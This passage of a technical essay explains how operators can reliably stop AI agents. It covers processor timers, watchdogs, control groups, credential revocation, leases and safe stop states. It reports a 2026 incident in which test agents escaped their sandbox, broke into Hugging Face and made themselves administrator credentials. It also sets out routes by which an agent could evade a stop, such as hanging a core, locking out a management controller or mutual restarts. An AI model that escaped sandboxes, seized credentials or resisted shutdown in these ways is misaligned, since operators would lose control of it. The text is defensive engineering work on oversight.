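Killing a process or pausing a virtual machine works only if the underlying computer can take back control of the processor. This requires the five conditions set out earlier. All five have failed on real machines, sometimes because of a hardware flaw and sometimes because someone gave up the guarantee for speed or convenience.

### How each condition has failed

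Only privileged code may set the timer, and it can also leave the timer off. Linux can stop the regular timer interrupt, or tick, on chosen processor cores. The Linux kernel documentation's *NO_HZ* explains that a core with a single task has nothing to switch to, so each tick only slows the task down. In large scientific calculations, a delay on one core holds up all the others, because every core waits for the slowest one at each step. By default, no core stops its tick while running a single task. An administrator lists the cores that may do so at boot, and at least one core must keep its tick so that the system can keep time.

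On a listed core, the bound T can grow from a few milliseconds to about a second because, according to the documentation, the kernel still needs an occasional tick for its own bookkeeping. The kernel can end a process there sooner by sending an interrupt from another core, but the guarantee then also depends on that core.

On Linux, programs that were given access to hardware ports could also switch off interrupts. Processors of the x86 family, which Intel and AMD make, have 65,536 input/output ports, numbered channels through which software controls older devices. A program with administrator rights could use the system call iopl to gain access to all of them. Gleixner (2019), in *[patch 0/9] x86/iopl*, complained that the hardware's designers had tied this access to the ability to switch interrupts off and on. A program that switched interrupts off and then entered an endless loop could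 lock up the machine. Gleixner worried more about the kernel's own code, much of which assumed that interrupts are on whenever a process is running.

Corbet (2019), in *Emulated iopl()*, describes the repair, which uses an x86 bitmap with one bit for each port. The bitmap grants access to ports without any power over interrupts, and the kernel now responds to iopl by giving the program one that opens every port. Molnar (2019), in *[GIT PULL] x86/iopl changes for v5.5*, submitted the change for Linux 5.5. Gleixner had looked for programs that relied on masking interrupts and found only a very old version of X, the Unix graphics system.

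In September 2021, developers learned that the repair had broken another such program, HP's hp-health package, which monitors the condition of servers. The kernel developers responded with a patch, reviewed by Gleixner (2021), that makes the masking instructions do nothing in such programs and warns the user. Agents' permissions can bundle powers in the same way. For example, permission to edit a project's files may also cover the file that holds the harness's settings.

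A process must also be unable to alter the kernel's memory. In *RISCover*, Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025) ran the same short instruction sequences on eight RISC-V processors and looked for results that differed. Within a second they found an instruction on two T-Head processors, the C910 and C920, that writes directly to physical memory, skipping the address translation that normally confines a process to its own memory. They named the flaw GhostWrite and used it from an ordinary user's program to overwrite part of the kernel and then part of the firmware beneath it. The attack succeeded every time on three C910 boards. The researchers did not alter the timer's handler, but a program that can write anywhere in memory could replace it. Linux has blocked GhostWrite since version 6.14 by disabling the processor's vector unit, which does arithmetic on many numbers at once.

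Hardware can also fail to deliver an interrupt. In the late 1990s, an unprivileged program could hang some Cyrix processors with a short loop, a flaw known as the coma bug. The loop repeated an uninterruptible instruction, and each repetition started before the previous one finished. The processor therefore never reached a point where it could accept an interrupt, even though interrupts weren't masked.

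Newer chips have such flaws too. Thomas and colleagues found that an unprivileged program could halt three of the eight processors they tested. Their automated search found the three flaws within 2, 15 and 50 minutes. The attack also worked from inside a Docker container, a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest. An operating-system sandbox cannot prevent it, because any program may execute the instructions involved. Makers of x86 processors can often repair flaws by updating microcode, the low-level code inside the chip, but these RISC-V processors have no such mechanism. CISPA, the German research centre where Thomas works, reported that nobody had found a viable mitigation for the flaw in the C906, one of the three processors.

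Virtual machines do not necessarily contain the problem. When a program causes an error, such as a badly aligned memory access, the processor jumps to a handler for that error. The Xen Project's *x86* (2015), a security advisory for the Xen hypervisor, covers two flaws, CVE-2015-5307 and CVE-2015-8104, that let a malicious guest make the jump cause the same error again, in an endless loop. According to the processor's specification, an ordinary or non-maskable interrupt should have broken at least some of these loops, but in tests neither did. A guest could therefore hold a physical core indefinitely, and the flaws affected x86 processors from every manufacturer. Xen's developers worked around them by having the hypervisor intercept the error before the processor tried to deliver it.

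A program that hangs a processor also stops itself, so an agent can't use these flaws to keep working on the same core. But an agent running on several machines could hang the one that holds the software meant to stop it and keep working on the others. The program that sends stop orders should therefore run on a computer where the agent cannot execute code.

Even a kernel that has regained control may not end a process at once. On Linux, the kill signal does not take effect while a process is in uninterruptible sleep, also called D state. *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (Down, 2024) gives the example of a disk that copies data straight into a process's memory. The kernel has to keep that memory reserved until the disk has finished, so it delays the kill signal until then. If the disk never finishes, the process is never killed. The service manager systemd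 then marks the service as failed and leaves the next step to the administrator, who may have to reboot.

An agent's process in this state executes none of its own instructions. But a disk transfer may finish after the operator orders a stop, and a controller that waits for the process to disappear may wait forever. A halt channel should report this as a failed stop, as systemd does.

The kernel's developers have reduced the number of these cases. Wilcox (2007), in *[PATCH 0/5] TASK_KILLABLE*, introduced a kind of sleep that only fatal signals can interrupt. The kernel can use it wherever a process can safely die mid-wait, and Down counted 539 lines of kernel code that refer to it. The kill signal still can't interrupt some waits, including a write to a file system that an administrator has frozen to take a snapshot. Down describes how to create both kinds of sleeping process, so engineers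 can test how their shutdown software handles them.

### Adding another timer at a lower level

When a timer fails to bring control back, engineers have often added another at a level the stuck software cannot block. Linux has two such detectors, described in the kernel documentation's *Softlockup detector and hardlockup detector (aka nmi_watchdog)*. With the default settings, they work as follows.

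1. Every four seconds, a timer interrupt on each core wakes a small high-priority job, which records the time.
2. If the job has not run for 20 seconds, the timer's handler reports a "soft lockup". The core still accepts interrupts, but the kernel is looping and no other task can run.
3. Every ten seconds, a non-maskable interrupt checks whether the core has received any of those timer interrupts. If it hasn't, the handler reports a "hard lockup", which means that ordinary interrupts no longer get through.

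By default, both detectors only write a report when they detect a lockup, and the core stays locked up. An administrator can set the kernel to crash instead and reboot after a delay. For a halt channel, this setting matters more than the detection, because writing a report doesn't stop the agent.

The endless exception loops of 2015 blocked non-maskable interrupts too, so Intel added a timer at a still lower level. The feature, called notify VM exit, measures how long a guest has run without reaching a point where the processor could accept an interrupt. If that time exceeds a set limit, the processor leaves the guest and returns to the hypervisor. Qiang, in *[PATCH v3] KVM*, submitted support for it to KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, in February 2022. The patch recommends a limit of about 128,000 ticks of the processor's crystal clock, or a few milliseconds at common crystal frequencies.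 It applies the same limit to any virtual machine that a guest starts inside itself, so a guest cannot escape it by nesting.

That version of the patch left the feature off because the developers did not want to kill a well-behaved guest. In rare cases, the forced exit corrupts the guest's state so that the guest can't continue. The version in *KVM*, a copy of the final change, lets the software that manages virtual machines switch the feature on for each one separately. An operator who rents machines to strangers might accept a small risk to a guest in exchange for the bound on T, but one who runs only trusted programs might not.

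### Watchdog chips and power switches

All of these timers are part of the processor they guard. An external watchdog is a separate chip that counts down and resets the machine when it reaches zero. To prevent a reset, software on the machine has to keep signaling the chip to restart the count. If the software hangs, the signals stop and the chip resets the machine, even if the processor no longer accepts interrupts.

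A simple watchdog can miss a hang if the program is stuck in a short loop that includes the signal, because the loop keeps restarting the count. A windowed watchdog also rejects signals that come too early. If the window opens 60 milliseconds after the last signal and closes at 100 milliseconds, a healthy program that signals every 75 milliseconds keeps the machine running. A program stuck in a loop that signals every 2 milliseconds causes a reset, and so does a program that stops signaling.

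The watchdog needs its own clock to time the signals correctly. Suppose a fault slows the processor's clock to a tenth of its normal speed, so that the signals arrive every 750 milliseconds. If the watchdog shared that clock, its 100-millisecond window would stretch to a full second and it would miss the fault. With its own clock, it would reset the machine after 100 milliseconds. The watchdog also needs a separate power supply, because a voltage dip that hangs the processor could otherwise disable the watchdog at the same moment.

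Even on good hardware, an agent may be able to control the watchdog. Many watchdogs accept a command to switch off, so an agent with administrator rights could disable one unless the watchdog's settings lock until the next reset. The agent could also disable the program that normally sends the signals and send them itself. If the agent is one of the services that start at boot, a reset stops it only until the machine starts up again. A watchdog that is part of a halt channel should therefore cut the power, or restart the machine into a state that waits for a person.

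An ordinary watchdog checks only that some software is still running, which may be true while an agent does serious harm. The program that signals the watchdog can first check for a recent message from the operator's controller. The watchdog then works as a lease, and the agent stops if the controller becomes unreachable. The drawback is that a network failure also stops the agent.

Operators can also cut the power remotely. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main board that has its own processor and standby power and can switch the server off. But an administrator on the server can often change this controller's settings, including its passwords, through an internal connection. An agent with the same rights could lock the operator out. A switched power strip in the rack avoids this problem if it is on a network that the server cannot reach.

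### Safeguards that fail together

Several layers of timers are less safe than they look if one cause can disable more than one of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The kernel documentation for Linux explains that its lockup detectors need the regular timer tick, so by default Linux turns them off on cores where an administrator has stopped the tick. If the kernel hangs on one of those cores, it has neither the tick nor the detectors that should have caught the hang. An administrator can turn the detectors back on for those cores with another setting, but has to know that stopping the tick turned them off.

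A simple model from reliability engineering shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of two stops fails on a fraction p of the occasions when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability p². Now suppose that a fraction β of each stop's failures has a cause that also disables the other. The probability that both fail is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

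With p = 1/1,000, two independent stops would fail together once in a million occasions. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), they fail together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Reducing each stop's other failures then does little good, because shared causes account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

The formula applies to failures that happen by chance. An agent trying to avoid a stop would look for a component that both stops depend on, and one successful attack on it would disable both, however rarely it fails by chance. For such an agent, the useful measure is whether it can reach a shared component.

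### Listing what a stop depends on

Someone who has to build or judge a halt channel can look for these weaknesses in a fixed order.

1. Start from the effect the stop should have and work backwards. Write down every component that has to work, including accounts, settings files, boot options, network links, clocks and power supplies.
2. Next to each component, write down which people and programs can change it. Include powers that come bundled with another permission, as masking did with iopl.
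3. If the agent can use any of those accounts or programs, remove its access or move the component out of its reach.
4. For each component, ask what would take over if it hung. Add the answer to the list and repeat the questions for it.
5. Stop when the only thing left to depend on is physical, such as a relay, a cable or a person in the room.
6. Make a separate list for the backup stop and look for components that appear on both.

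The table applies this to an agent in a virtual machine on a company's own server. The operator normally pauses the virtual machine from a control program on another computer, and the backup is a switched power strip.

| Component | Who can change it | What happens if it fails | What can act next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program and operator's account | Operators; whoever runs the login service | No order goes out | Power strip, if it has a separate login |
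| Network to the server | Network staff | The order never arrives | A lease that expires on the server |
| Hypervisor and its boot settings | Server administrators; the update service | A core hangs, or has no tick | Lockup detector, if it covers that core and triggers a reboot |
| Processor and microcode | Manufacturer; administrators who install updates | No interrupt gets through | External watchdog |
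| Watchdog chip | Administrators, until its settings lock | The machine stays hung | Power strip |
| Power strip | Facilities staff | The relay stays closed | A person who pulls the plug |

If the control program and the power strip both use the company's central login service, an outage there disables both of them. The same happens if the agent obtains an administrator's password for that service. The fix is easy in this case, since the power strip can have its own local account. The last step requires someone near enough to reach the plug, so the list should also include who that is overnight.

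### What a verified kernel adds

Testing can find faults in a component on the list but can't show that none remain. For the kernel, a mathematical proof can go further. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which is small. Its developers have proved, with a computer checking each step, that its C code follows a precise specification. A compiler could still introduce errors when it translates the C code for the processor, but Heiser (2026) explains that a separate proof covers the translated program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that its security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors were complete, with a proof of confidentiality added to the earlier proofs of correctness and integrity.

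For a halt channel, these proofs are relevant mainly to two conditions: a process cannot alter the kernel's memory, and the kernel does not crash or loop forever when it regains control. But they assume that the hardware meets its specification and that the code that starts the machine works correctly. On a C906 processor, the halting flaw would stop seL4 just as it stops Linux. A proof also doesn't determine which process the kernel should stop, so if the software that sets the scheduling policy gives the agent another turn, a correct kernel will run the agent.

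The kernel must also respond soon enough, as well as correctly. seL4 masks interrupts most of the time it is running, so an interrupt may have to wait for the kernel to finish what it is doing. The bound T therefore includes the longest time the kernel can run without accepting an interrupt. Heiser describes seL4 as the only kernel with memory protection known to have a sound analysis of this worst case.

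Such an analysis divides the kernel's code into blocks, which are runs of instructions with no branches inside them. For each block b, the engineers work out the longest time c_b the processor could take to execute it. If block b runs x_b times, the total time is the sum of c_b × x_b over all the blocks. A solver then finds the largest total over the paths the program could follow, with a fixed limit on how many times each loop repeats.

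*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) describes ongoing work to revive this analysis for a current RISC-V version of the kernel. That version has only 154 functions and about 3,200 blocks. But the analysis treats a block separately for each chain of calls that can lead to it, which raises the number of blocks to 1.5 million and gives the solver 3.1 million variables. A kernel the size of Linux would be far harder to analyse, which is a practical reason for Anderson's demand that an enforcement mechanism be small.

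This version has an option called MCS (mixed-criticality support), which requires programs to have permission to use processor time. A thread can run only if it has a budget, such as 2 milliseconds in every 10, and the kernel stops running it when the budget is used up. An operator could therefore halt an agent's local processes by withdrawing their budgets, without needing their cooperation or destroying their state.

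The proofs for this option have lagged behind. The seL4 Foundation's 2024 slides list finished proofs for the single-core kernel without MCS, with 18 of 32 configurations verified. For MCS, the developers had proved properties of the abstract design but were still connecting it to the code. The foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a framework covering about 500 C functions was ready, and that the foundation needed more money to complete the proof. The foundation plans to make MCS the default once the proof is finished.

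The proofs do not yet cover timing leaks, the weakness that Guillotine's separate cores are meant to remove. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards proving that the kernel prevents them. A buyer told that a product runs on a verified kernel should ask which configuration and how many cores the proof covers, and whether the product uses the same setup.

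## Making the stop reach everything the agent has started

A timer interrupt returns control of one processor to the kernel, but an agent's activity rarely stays on one processor. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to keep a website's tests passing overnight. By midnight the agent may have started a test server in the background and two sub-agents that edit files, set the system's scheduler to launch a job at 3 a.m., and rented a cloud machine to run the slowest tests. If the programmer kills the harness, the sub-agents stop only if they run inside it. The test server and the cloud machine keep running, and the scheduled job still launches at 3 a.m.

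### Stopping a task by its identifier

Harnesses often give each background command an identifier so that someone can stop it later. Li and colleagues tested whether this works as part of their comparison of agents with operating systems. They ran Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 five times each, with a script in place of the model so that the model's choices could not affect the outcome. They judged each result by what was still running in the container and ignored the tools' messages.

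Each program behaved the same way in all five runs. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped only the intended task, by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and the identifiers it listed belonged to wrapper shells.

A wrapper shell is a command interpreter that the harness starts so that the shell can start the actual command. It gives a stop an easy way to miss:

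1. The harness starts a shell, which the operating system numbers 410, and records 410 as the task's identifier.
2. The shell starts the test server, which becomes process 411.
3. The user orders a stop, and the harness kills process 410.
4. Process 411 keeps running, because Unix-like systems do not automatically end a process when its parent dies. The kernel gives it a new parent, usually process 1, known as init.

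Process 411 is now an orphan. Nothing in the process tree connects it to the agent any more, so a tool that searches down the tree from the harness will not find it. The process that survived Claude Code's stop also had init as its parent.

Claude Code's failure is the most dangerous of these results, because the user believes the task has ended and no longer has an entry from which to try stopping it again. A Gemini CLI user at least knows to stop the task through the operating system. Codex CLI's method can also fail, because a program can ignore Ctrl-C, so a harness should follow it with a kill signal if the process is still running a few seconds later.

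Li and colleagues notified the vendors, who may since have fixed the fault. The researchers recommend using an identifier that covers a process and all its descendants, and verifying that the stop worked.

### Robin Hood and Friar Tuck

Even a correct list of processes can go out of date while the operator is working through it, as happens in an old programmers' story. *A Classic Tale* (Bennett, 1995) gives a version set in the mid-1970s, in which staff at Motorola found a flaw in Xerox's CP-V time-sharing system that gave an ordinary program full privileges. Xerox left the flaw unfixed for months. To make their point, the Motorola staff wrote two programs, Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, and ran them on Xerox's own development machine, where the programs rewound tapes in the middle of jobs and printed insults on the console.

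When someone killed either Robin Hood or Friar Tuck, the other program detected it and started a new copy within a few milliseconds. Xerox's programmers could stop them only by killing both at the same moment, which was very difficult, or by crashing the machine. They crashed it, but both programs came back when it restarted because they had added themselves to the list of programs launched at boot. The programmers finally removed them by starting from a clean tape and reinstalling the core of the system.

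Bennett's copy came through a chain of forwarded emails, so some details may be embellished. The mechanism is plausible, though, and much ordinary software now works this way by design. A service manager restarts a program that crashes, and cluster software replaces a container that disappears. If an agent's harness runs under such a manager, an operator who kills the harness may find a new one running seconds later. To prevent this, the operator has to tell the manager to stop the service. Two agents assigned to keep each other running would create the same problem as in the story, even without malice.

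The remedy is to prevent new starts, then freeze every process in the group, and only then kill them. A frozen process executes no instructions, so it can't detect that its partner has died. The operator must also remove anything that would restart the agent later, such as boot entries and scheduled jobs. When Li and colleagues resumed a Claude Code session, a scheduled task from the earlier session was still there, although it did not run during the 200 seconds they waited.

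### Groups that a process cannot leave

To freeze or kill a group of processes, the operator needs the kernel to keep track of its members. Unix-like systems have long had process groups, and one signal reaches every process in a group. However, a process can leave its group by starting a new session, as background programs routinely do. A process group is therefore enough to stop a cooperative test server, but not a program written to survive being stopped.

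Linux control groups are harder to escape. A new process joins its parent's control group and stays there when the parent dies, so the orphaned process 411 would still be a member. It can't move itself to another group unless it has permission to write to the kernel's control-group files. Since version 5.14, released in 2021, Linux has had a single operation that kills every process in a control group and its subgroups, including any that start while the operation is running. Robin Hood and Friar Tuck could not have survived it by restarting each other.

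A control group still misses processes that another service starts on the agent's behalf. If the agent schedules a script for 3 a.m., the system's scheduler becomes the script's parent, so the script belongs to the scheduler's group. The same happens when the agent uses a container service to start a container. Pausing a virtual machine stops these processes too, because the scheduler and the container service run inside it. However, the scheduled script will run later if someone resumes the machine without deleting the script.

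### Listing what an agent can start

A list of what is running now will miss a job the agent has scheduled for 3 a.m. It is better to list the ways the agent can start things, and to do so before it begins work.

1. Write down every tool and permission that can cause activity to begin or continue without the agent. Include the shell, schedulers, sub-agents, cloud accounts, automatic build systems and messages to other people's agents.
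2. For each route, name one object that would stop everything the agent started through it, such as a control group, a virtual machine, a cloud project or a credential.
3. If no such object exists, create it, for instance by giving the agent a cloud project of its own. If that is impossible, close the route or accept in writing that the stop won't reach it.
4. Record who can operate each object, and how to reach that person at night.
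5. Put the objects in order: whatever starts or restarts things comes first, then whatever is running, then anything left over.
6. After a stop, count what remains from outside the agent, and repeat until the count stays at zero.

For the overnight agent, the list might look like this.

| What the agent started | What stops it as a group | What that misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test server and other local commands | Control group | Processes that another local service started |
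| Scheduled job | The virtual machine, or the agent's account with the scheduler | A job on somebody else's scheduler |
| Sub-agents | The virtual machine, plus the key with which they all call the model | Agents that belong to other people |
| Rented cloud machine | A cloud project that contains nothing else | Machines rented through another account |
| Requests to remote services | Credentials issued only to this agent | Requests that a service has already accepted |
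| Copies of the agent elsewhere | The key with which the copies call the model | Copies that use another key, or a model stored locally |

The model provider can often still stop the copy described in the last row. Most agents call a model on the provider's computers, so a copy usually contains only the harness, the history and a key. If the provider disables the key, the copy gets no more replies from the model, wherever it is running. This does not work if the agent can copy the model file too.

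Sub-agents may need only one entry on the list of things to disable, but disabling that entry has to stop them all. An operator who gives each sub-agent a separate key has to disable every key, and any sub-agent that can create keys can add more. One parent key that controls the others avoids this.

### Revoking credentials

On a remote service, the operator usually has no process to kill. The agent acts there through a credential, such as a password, key or token, and the operator can ask the service to stop accepting it. But if the agent shares its user's key, revoking it also locks out the user and the user's other programs, and people hesitate to do that in an emergency. An agent should therefore have its own credentials.

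Revocation may also take time. Many services issue tokens that contain an expiry time and a signature, and a server that checks only these will accept a token until it expires, even if the issuer has cancelled it. With one-hour tokens, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after revocation. Existing connections may stay open even after the credential stops being valid, because some services check it only when a connection opens.

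The agent may have access to more credentials than its operator gave it. Programs often keep keys in environment variables, and Li and colleagues found that under all three coding agents, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked the agents to read such a secret, the agents printed the value in 9 of 15 runs. Codex CLI's agent printed it every time, and Gemini CLI's masked it every time. After an incident, the operator should replace every credential the agent could have read and any account it created.

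Revoking a credential does not end work that a service has already accepted. A rented machine keeps running after its owner deletes the key that ordered it, so the operator has to shut it down separately, from an account the agent can't use. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose fixed rules for ending an agent: cancel its outstanding tool calls, revoke its tokens, close its sessions and write a final record. If a call can't be cancelled, the system should record a plan for repairing its effects. The paper describes a reference architecture and doesn't measure how often such a clean-up succeeds, but the list is a sensible minimum. How to handle half-finished actions depends on the state in which the agent stops, which is a separate choice.

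### When a machine stops answering

If an operator sends a stop order to an agent on another machine and gets no reply, the machine may have stopped, it may still be running normally because the network lost the order, or it may have obeyed and the network lost its reply. The operator can't tell which of these happened, even by waiting longer. Engineers who build distributed systems, in which several computers do one job, have three ways to deal with this.

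One method is a lease, an expiring permission like the one Petrie proposed for chips. A small supervisor program runs beside the agent, where the agent can't alter it.

1. The supervisor asks the operator's controller for permission to run the agent for 30 seconds, and notes the time at which it sent the request.
2. Every ten seconds it asks for a renewal. One request can therefore go missing without any harm.
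3. Each time the controller agrees, the 30 seconds begin again, counted from the moment the supervisor sent that request.
4. If the count runs out, the supervisor kills the agent's control group or has the virtual machine paused.

To stop the agent, the controller simply refuses to renew. It does not need to reach the machine, but it does need to know how long to wait, and that depends on the supervisor's clock. If the clock runs slow by a fraction ε, a lease of L seconds lasts L / (1 − ε) seconds of real time. With a 30-second lease and a clock that runs 1 percent slow, this gives

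30 / 0.99 ≈ 30.3 seconds.

A copy that loses contact immediately after a renewal will therefore stop within about 30.3 seconds, plus the short time it takes to kill the processes. When the supervisor starts counting matters more than the clock's error. If it started when the controller's reply arrived, and the reply took five seconds to arrive, the agent would run for 35.3 seconds after the controller granted the renewal.

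A clock that stops is a more realistic danger than one that drifts, because computer clocks are normally accurate to well within 1 percent. Linux has one clock that pauses while the machine is asleep and another that keeps running. If the supervisor uses the one that pauses, a laptop that goes to sleep with 20 seconds left on its lease will still have 20 seconds left when it wakes up an hour later.

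Even with the right clock, a sleeping machine can wake after its lease has expired and send one more request before the supervisor acts. Fencing lets the service receiving that request refuse it. The controller gives each new lease a higher number, the agent includes the number in its requests, and the database or other service refuses any number below its current minimum. Suppose a copy with lease 7 goes silent and the controller starts a replacement with lease 8. Once the database receives a request numbered 8, it refuses the old copy's requests. If the operator wants to stop the agent without replacing it, no request numbered 8 will arrive, so the controller has to raise the minimum itself. Fencing works only on services that check the number, which rules out most public websites.

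Cutting the power is a physical way to make sure a machine has stopped. When a machine in a cluster stops responding, the cluster software can have a switched power supply cut its power before letting a second machine take over its disk. The takeover goes ahead only if the power supply confirms the cut. An operator can apply the same rule to an agent by treating a machine as running until its power switch reports that it is off.

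None of the three reverses what the agent has already done. A script that deletes 1,000 files a second deletes about 30,000 in 30.3 seconds. An email stays sent, a payment may have cleared, and other people may already have a secret that the agent published. A job that the agent started elsewhere can also keep running after the agent's lease expires, unless the job has a lease too.

### Stopping the same agents from two ends

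In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their number alone made them hard to stop one by one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts it at about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows who stopped what.

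| Date | Who acted | What they stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Nothing; they advised that the test run could continue | The test run |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI | An internal software service that agents had taken over, and the agents' credentials for it | Cyber tests, which resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | The intruders' access to its systems | Testing at OpenAI |
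| 19 July | OpenAI | Active runs of the test, from 17:37 UTC | Other work with the same family of models |
| 20 July | OpenAI | All new runs of the test, and outbound network access | Other work with the same family of models |
| 23 July | OpenAI | All the work it then knew of that used the family | One saved version of a model |
| 25 July | OpenAI | All training and use of the main model and its derivatives | The same saved version |
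| 29 July | OpenAI | The saved version | – |

The stop on 5 July closed one route to the internet but didn't change the agents' task. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and at six minutes past midnight UTC that night, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Closing one route seldom stops agents for long when new ones keep starting with the same goal and tools.

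Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had closed the weaknesses that let the intruders in, removed their foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first public statement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two security teams made contact.

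The exact time of that stop is less clear. Hugging Face's later technical timeline ends at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, but that is only the time of the last action its investigators recovered.

OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company on 17 July to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours after the alert, when nobody had yet connected the activity with the intrusion at Hugging Face. By then, agents had gained further control over the research systems.

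The attack was connected to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, after OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because the intruders had used them in the attack. The source had stayed unknown for a week after the last recovered action and for four days after Hugging Face's announcement. For most of that time, OpenAI could have stopped the agents themselves but did not know it needed to.

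Revoking individual credentials was not enough inside OpenAI, because agents had obtained the internal service's signing key during the intrusion. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the leftover material and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials. Cancelling credentials one by one does not stop an agent that can issue more, so the operator has to replace the signing key. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, which would not have appeared in any inventory of officially issued accounts.

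The last saved version turned up on 29 July, ten days after the first runs stopped and a day after OpenAI announced that the main model was out of use. A list of model names had not been enough to find every copy in use. OpenAI is now developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test. Responders would then have one group to stop, instead of the many they had in July.

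Such a tool will reach only OpenAI's own computers. The agents had also left software running on Hugging Face's machines and used accounts at several other companies, and only the owners of those systems could stop what was there. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that control over agents is divided among many actors in this way, and proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop wherever someone can halt an agent. In July, Hugging Face's stop worked because the company could cut off access to its own systems without first learning where the agents came from.

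## Killing, pausing and resuming: choosing the state to stop in

An operator who stops an agent and everything it has started has to choose between ending everything immediately, letting the agent finish something first, and freezing it so that it can continue later. The kernel can save everything a preempted process needs to continue, but an agent halfway through a payment or a server repair also depends on state held on other people's computers.

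### Signals and stop categories

Unix-like systems offer each of these choices as a signal. SIGKILL ends a process at once, while SIGTERM is a request for it to exit. SIGSTOP freezes a process with its memory intact until it receives SIGCONT. A program can't block or handle SIGSTOP, but once resumed it can infer from the clock that time has passed.

A frozen process also keeps the resources it was holding. If it has locked a database record, other programs that need the record must wait until someone resumes or kills the process. Freezing therefore suits an investigation that lasts minutes better than one that lasts days.

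Engineers who build machinery face a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What the machine does | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Kill every process without warning |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Let the current step finish, then kill |
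| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Pause between tool calls, with everything still in memory |

None of the categories matches SIGSTOP, which can halt a process between two instructions, because a moving machine has momentum and can't stop instantly. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. After a category 2 stop, a machine still has power available to move, just as a paused agent still has its credentials and may have scheduled jobs that will start without it.

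### When an abrupt stop is dangerous

An escalator needs two kinds of stop. Perez describes the Washington Metro's "glide stop", which slows an escalator to a halt within 60 inches so that riders don't pitch forward. The emergency button stops it at once, which can injure riders.

In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. As a backup, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a safe state if a measurement crosses a limit. A safe state is one in which a system can remain without doing harm, even with nobody controlling it.

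A self-driving car has no safe state in the fast lane of a motorway. If someone cuts power to its computer there, the car may crash, so it first has to slow down and pull over. Similarly, an aircraft has to land before its computers can be safely switched off.

An agent that summarises documents is safe to kill at any moment. But if an operator kills an agent that controls the valves filling a water tank just after it has opened one, the valve stays open and the tank overflows. Stopping the agent should therefore switch the valves to a simple controller with fixed settings, and each of the agent's commands should expire after a few minutes.

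The agent must not be able to alter that controller. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

A fallback for the agent may not be enough if the service itself has failed. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days to recover. Most of Israel's desalination capacity did shut down in early September 2026, because of a bacterial bloom.

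The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, does not define that state. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to define a safe state for each thing the agent controls, preferably before it starts work.

### The grace period

Software that manages services usually sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period, and then sends SIGKILL to whatever is still running. By default, the container program Docker waits 10 seconds, the cluster manager Kubernetes 30, and systemd usually 90.

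This wait is harder to justify for agents. It lets work end cleanly, but it also warns the agent and gives it time to act, and an agent with a reason to avoid the stop could use both to resist it. A model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 1,500 tokens in 30 seconds, enough for many short commands.

A rough calculation shows when the wait is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that the agent is doing harm, h the harm per second, g the grace period in seconds, and c the cost of cutting off a step halfway. The grace period is worth giving if

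p × h × g < c.

Suppose a half-finished step costs $200 to repair, a harmful agent does $100 of damage a second, and the grace period is 30 seconds. Waiting is then worthwhile only if p, the probability that the agent is harmful, is below 200/3,000, or about 7 percent. The formula assumes that harm is steady and that the grace period is long enough for the step to finish, but it still explains why an operator might allow a grace period for routine maintenance and none after an alarm.

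The operator can reduce the conflict by giving the tools time to finish but giving the model none. When a stop order arrives, the harness refuses all new tool calls and sends nothing more to the model, so the model gets no warning. A running call can finish if it is on a list of short, well-understood operations, such as writing a database record. The harness kills everything else, including any script the agent wrote, because such a script could contain its own SIGTERM handler.

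With this method, the operator loses anything that only the model could have provided, such as a note explaining a half-finished plan. The operator can ask for such notes at regular intervals during normal work, so that the model can't infer from a request that a stop is coming. In their comparison with operating systems, Li and colleagues list a stop signal with a grace period among the protections that agents still need.

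### A payment stopped halfway

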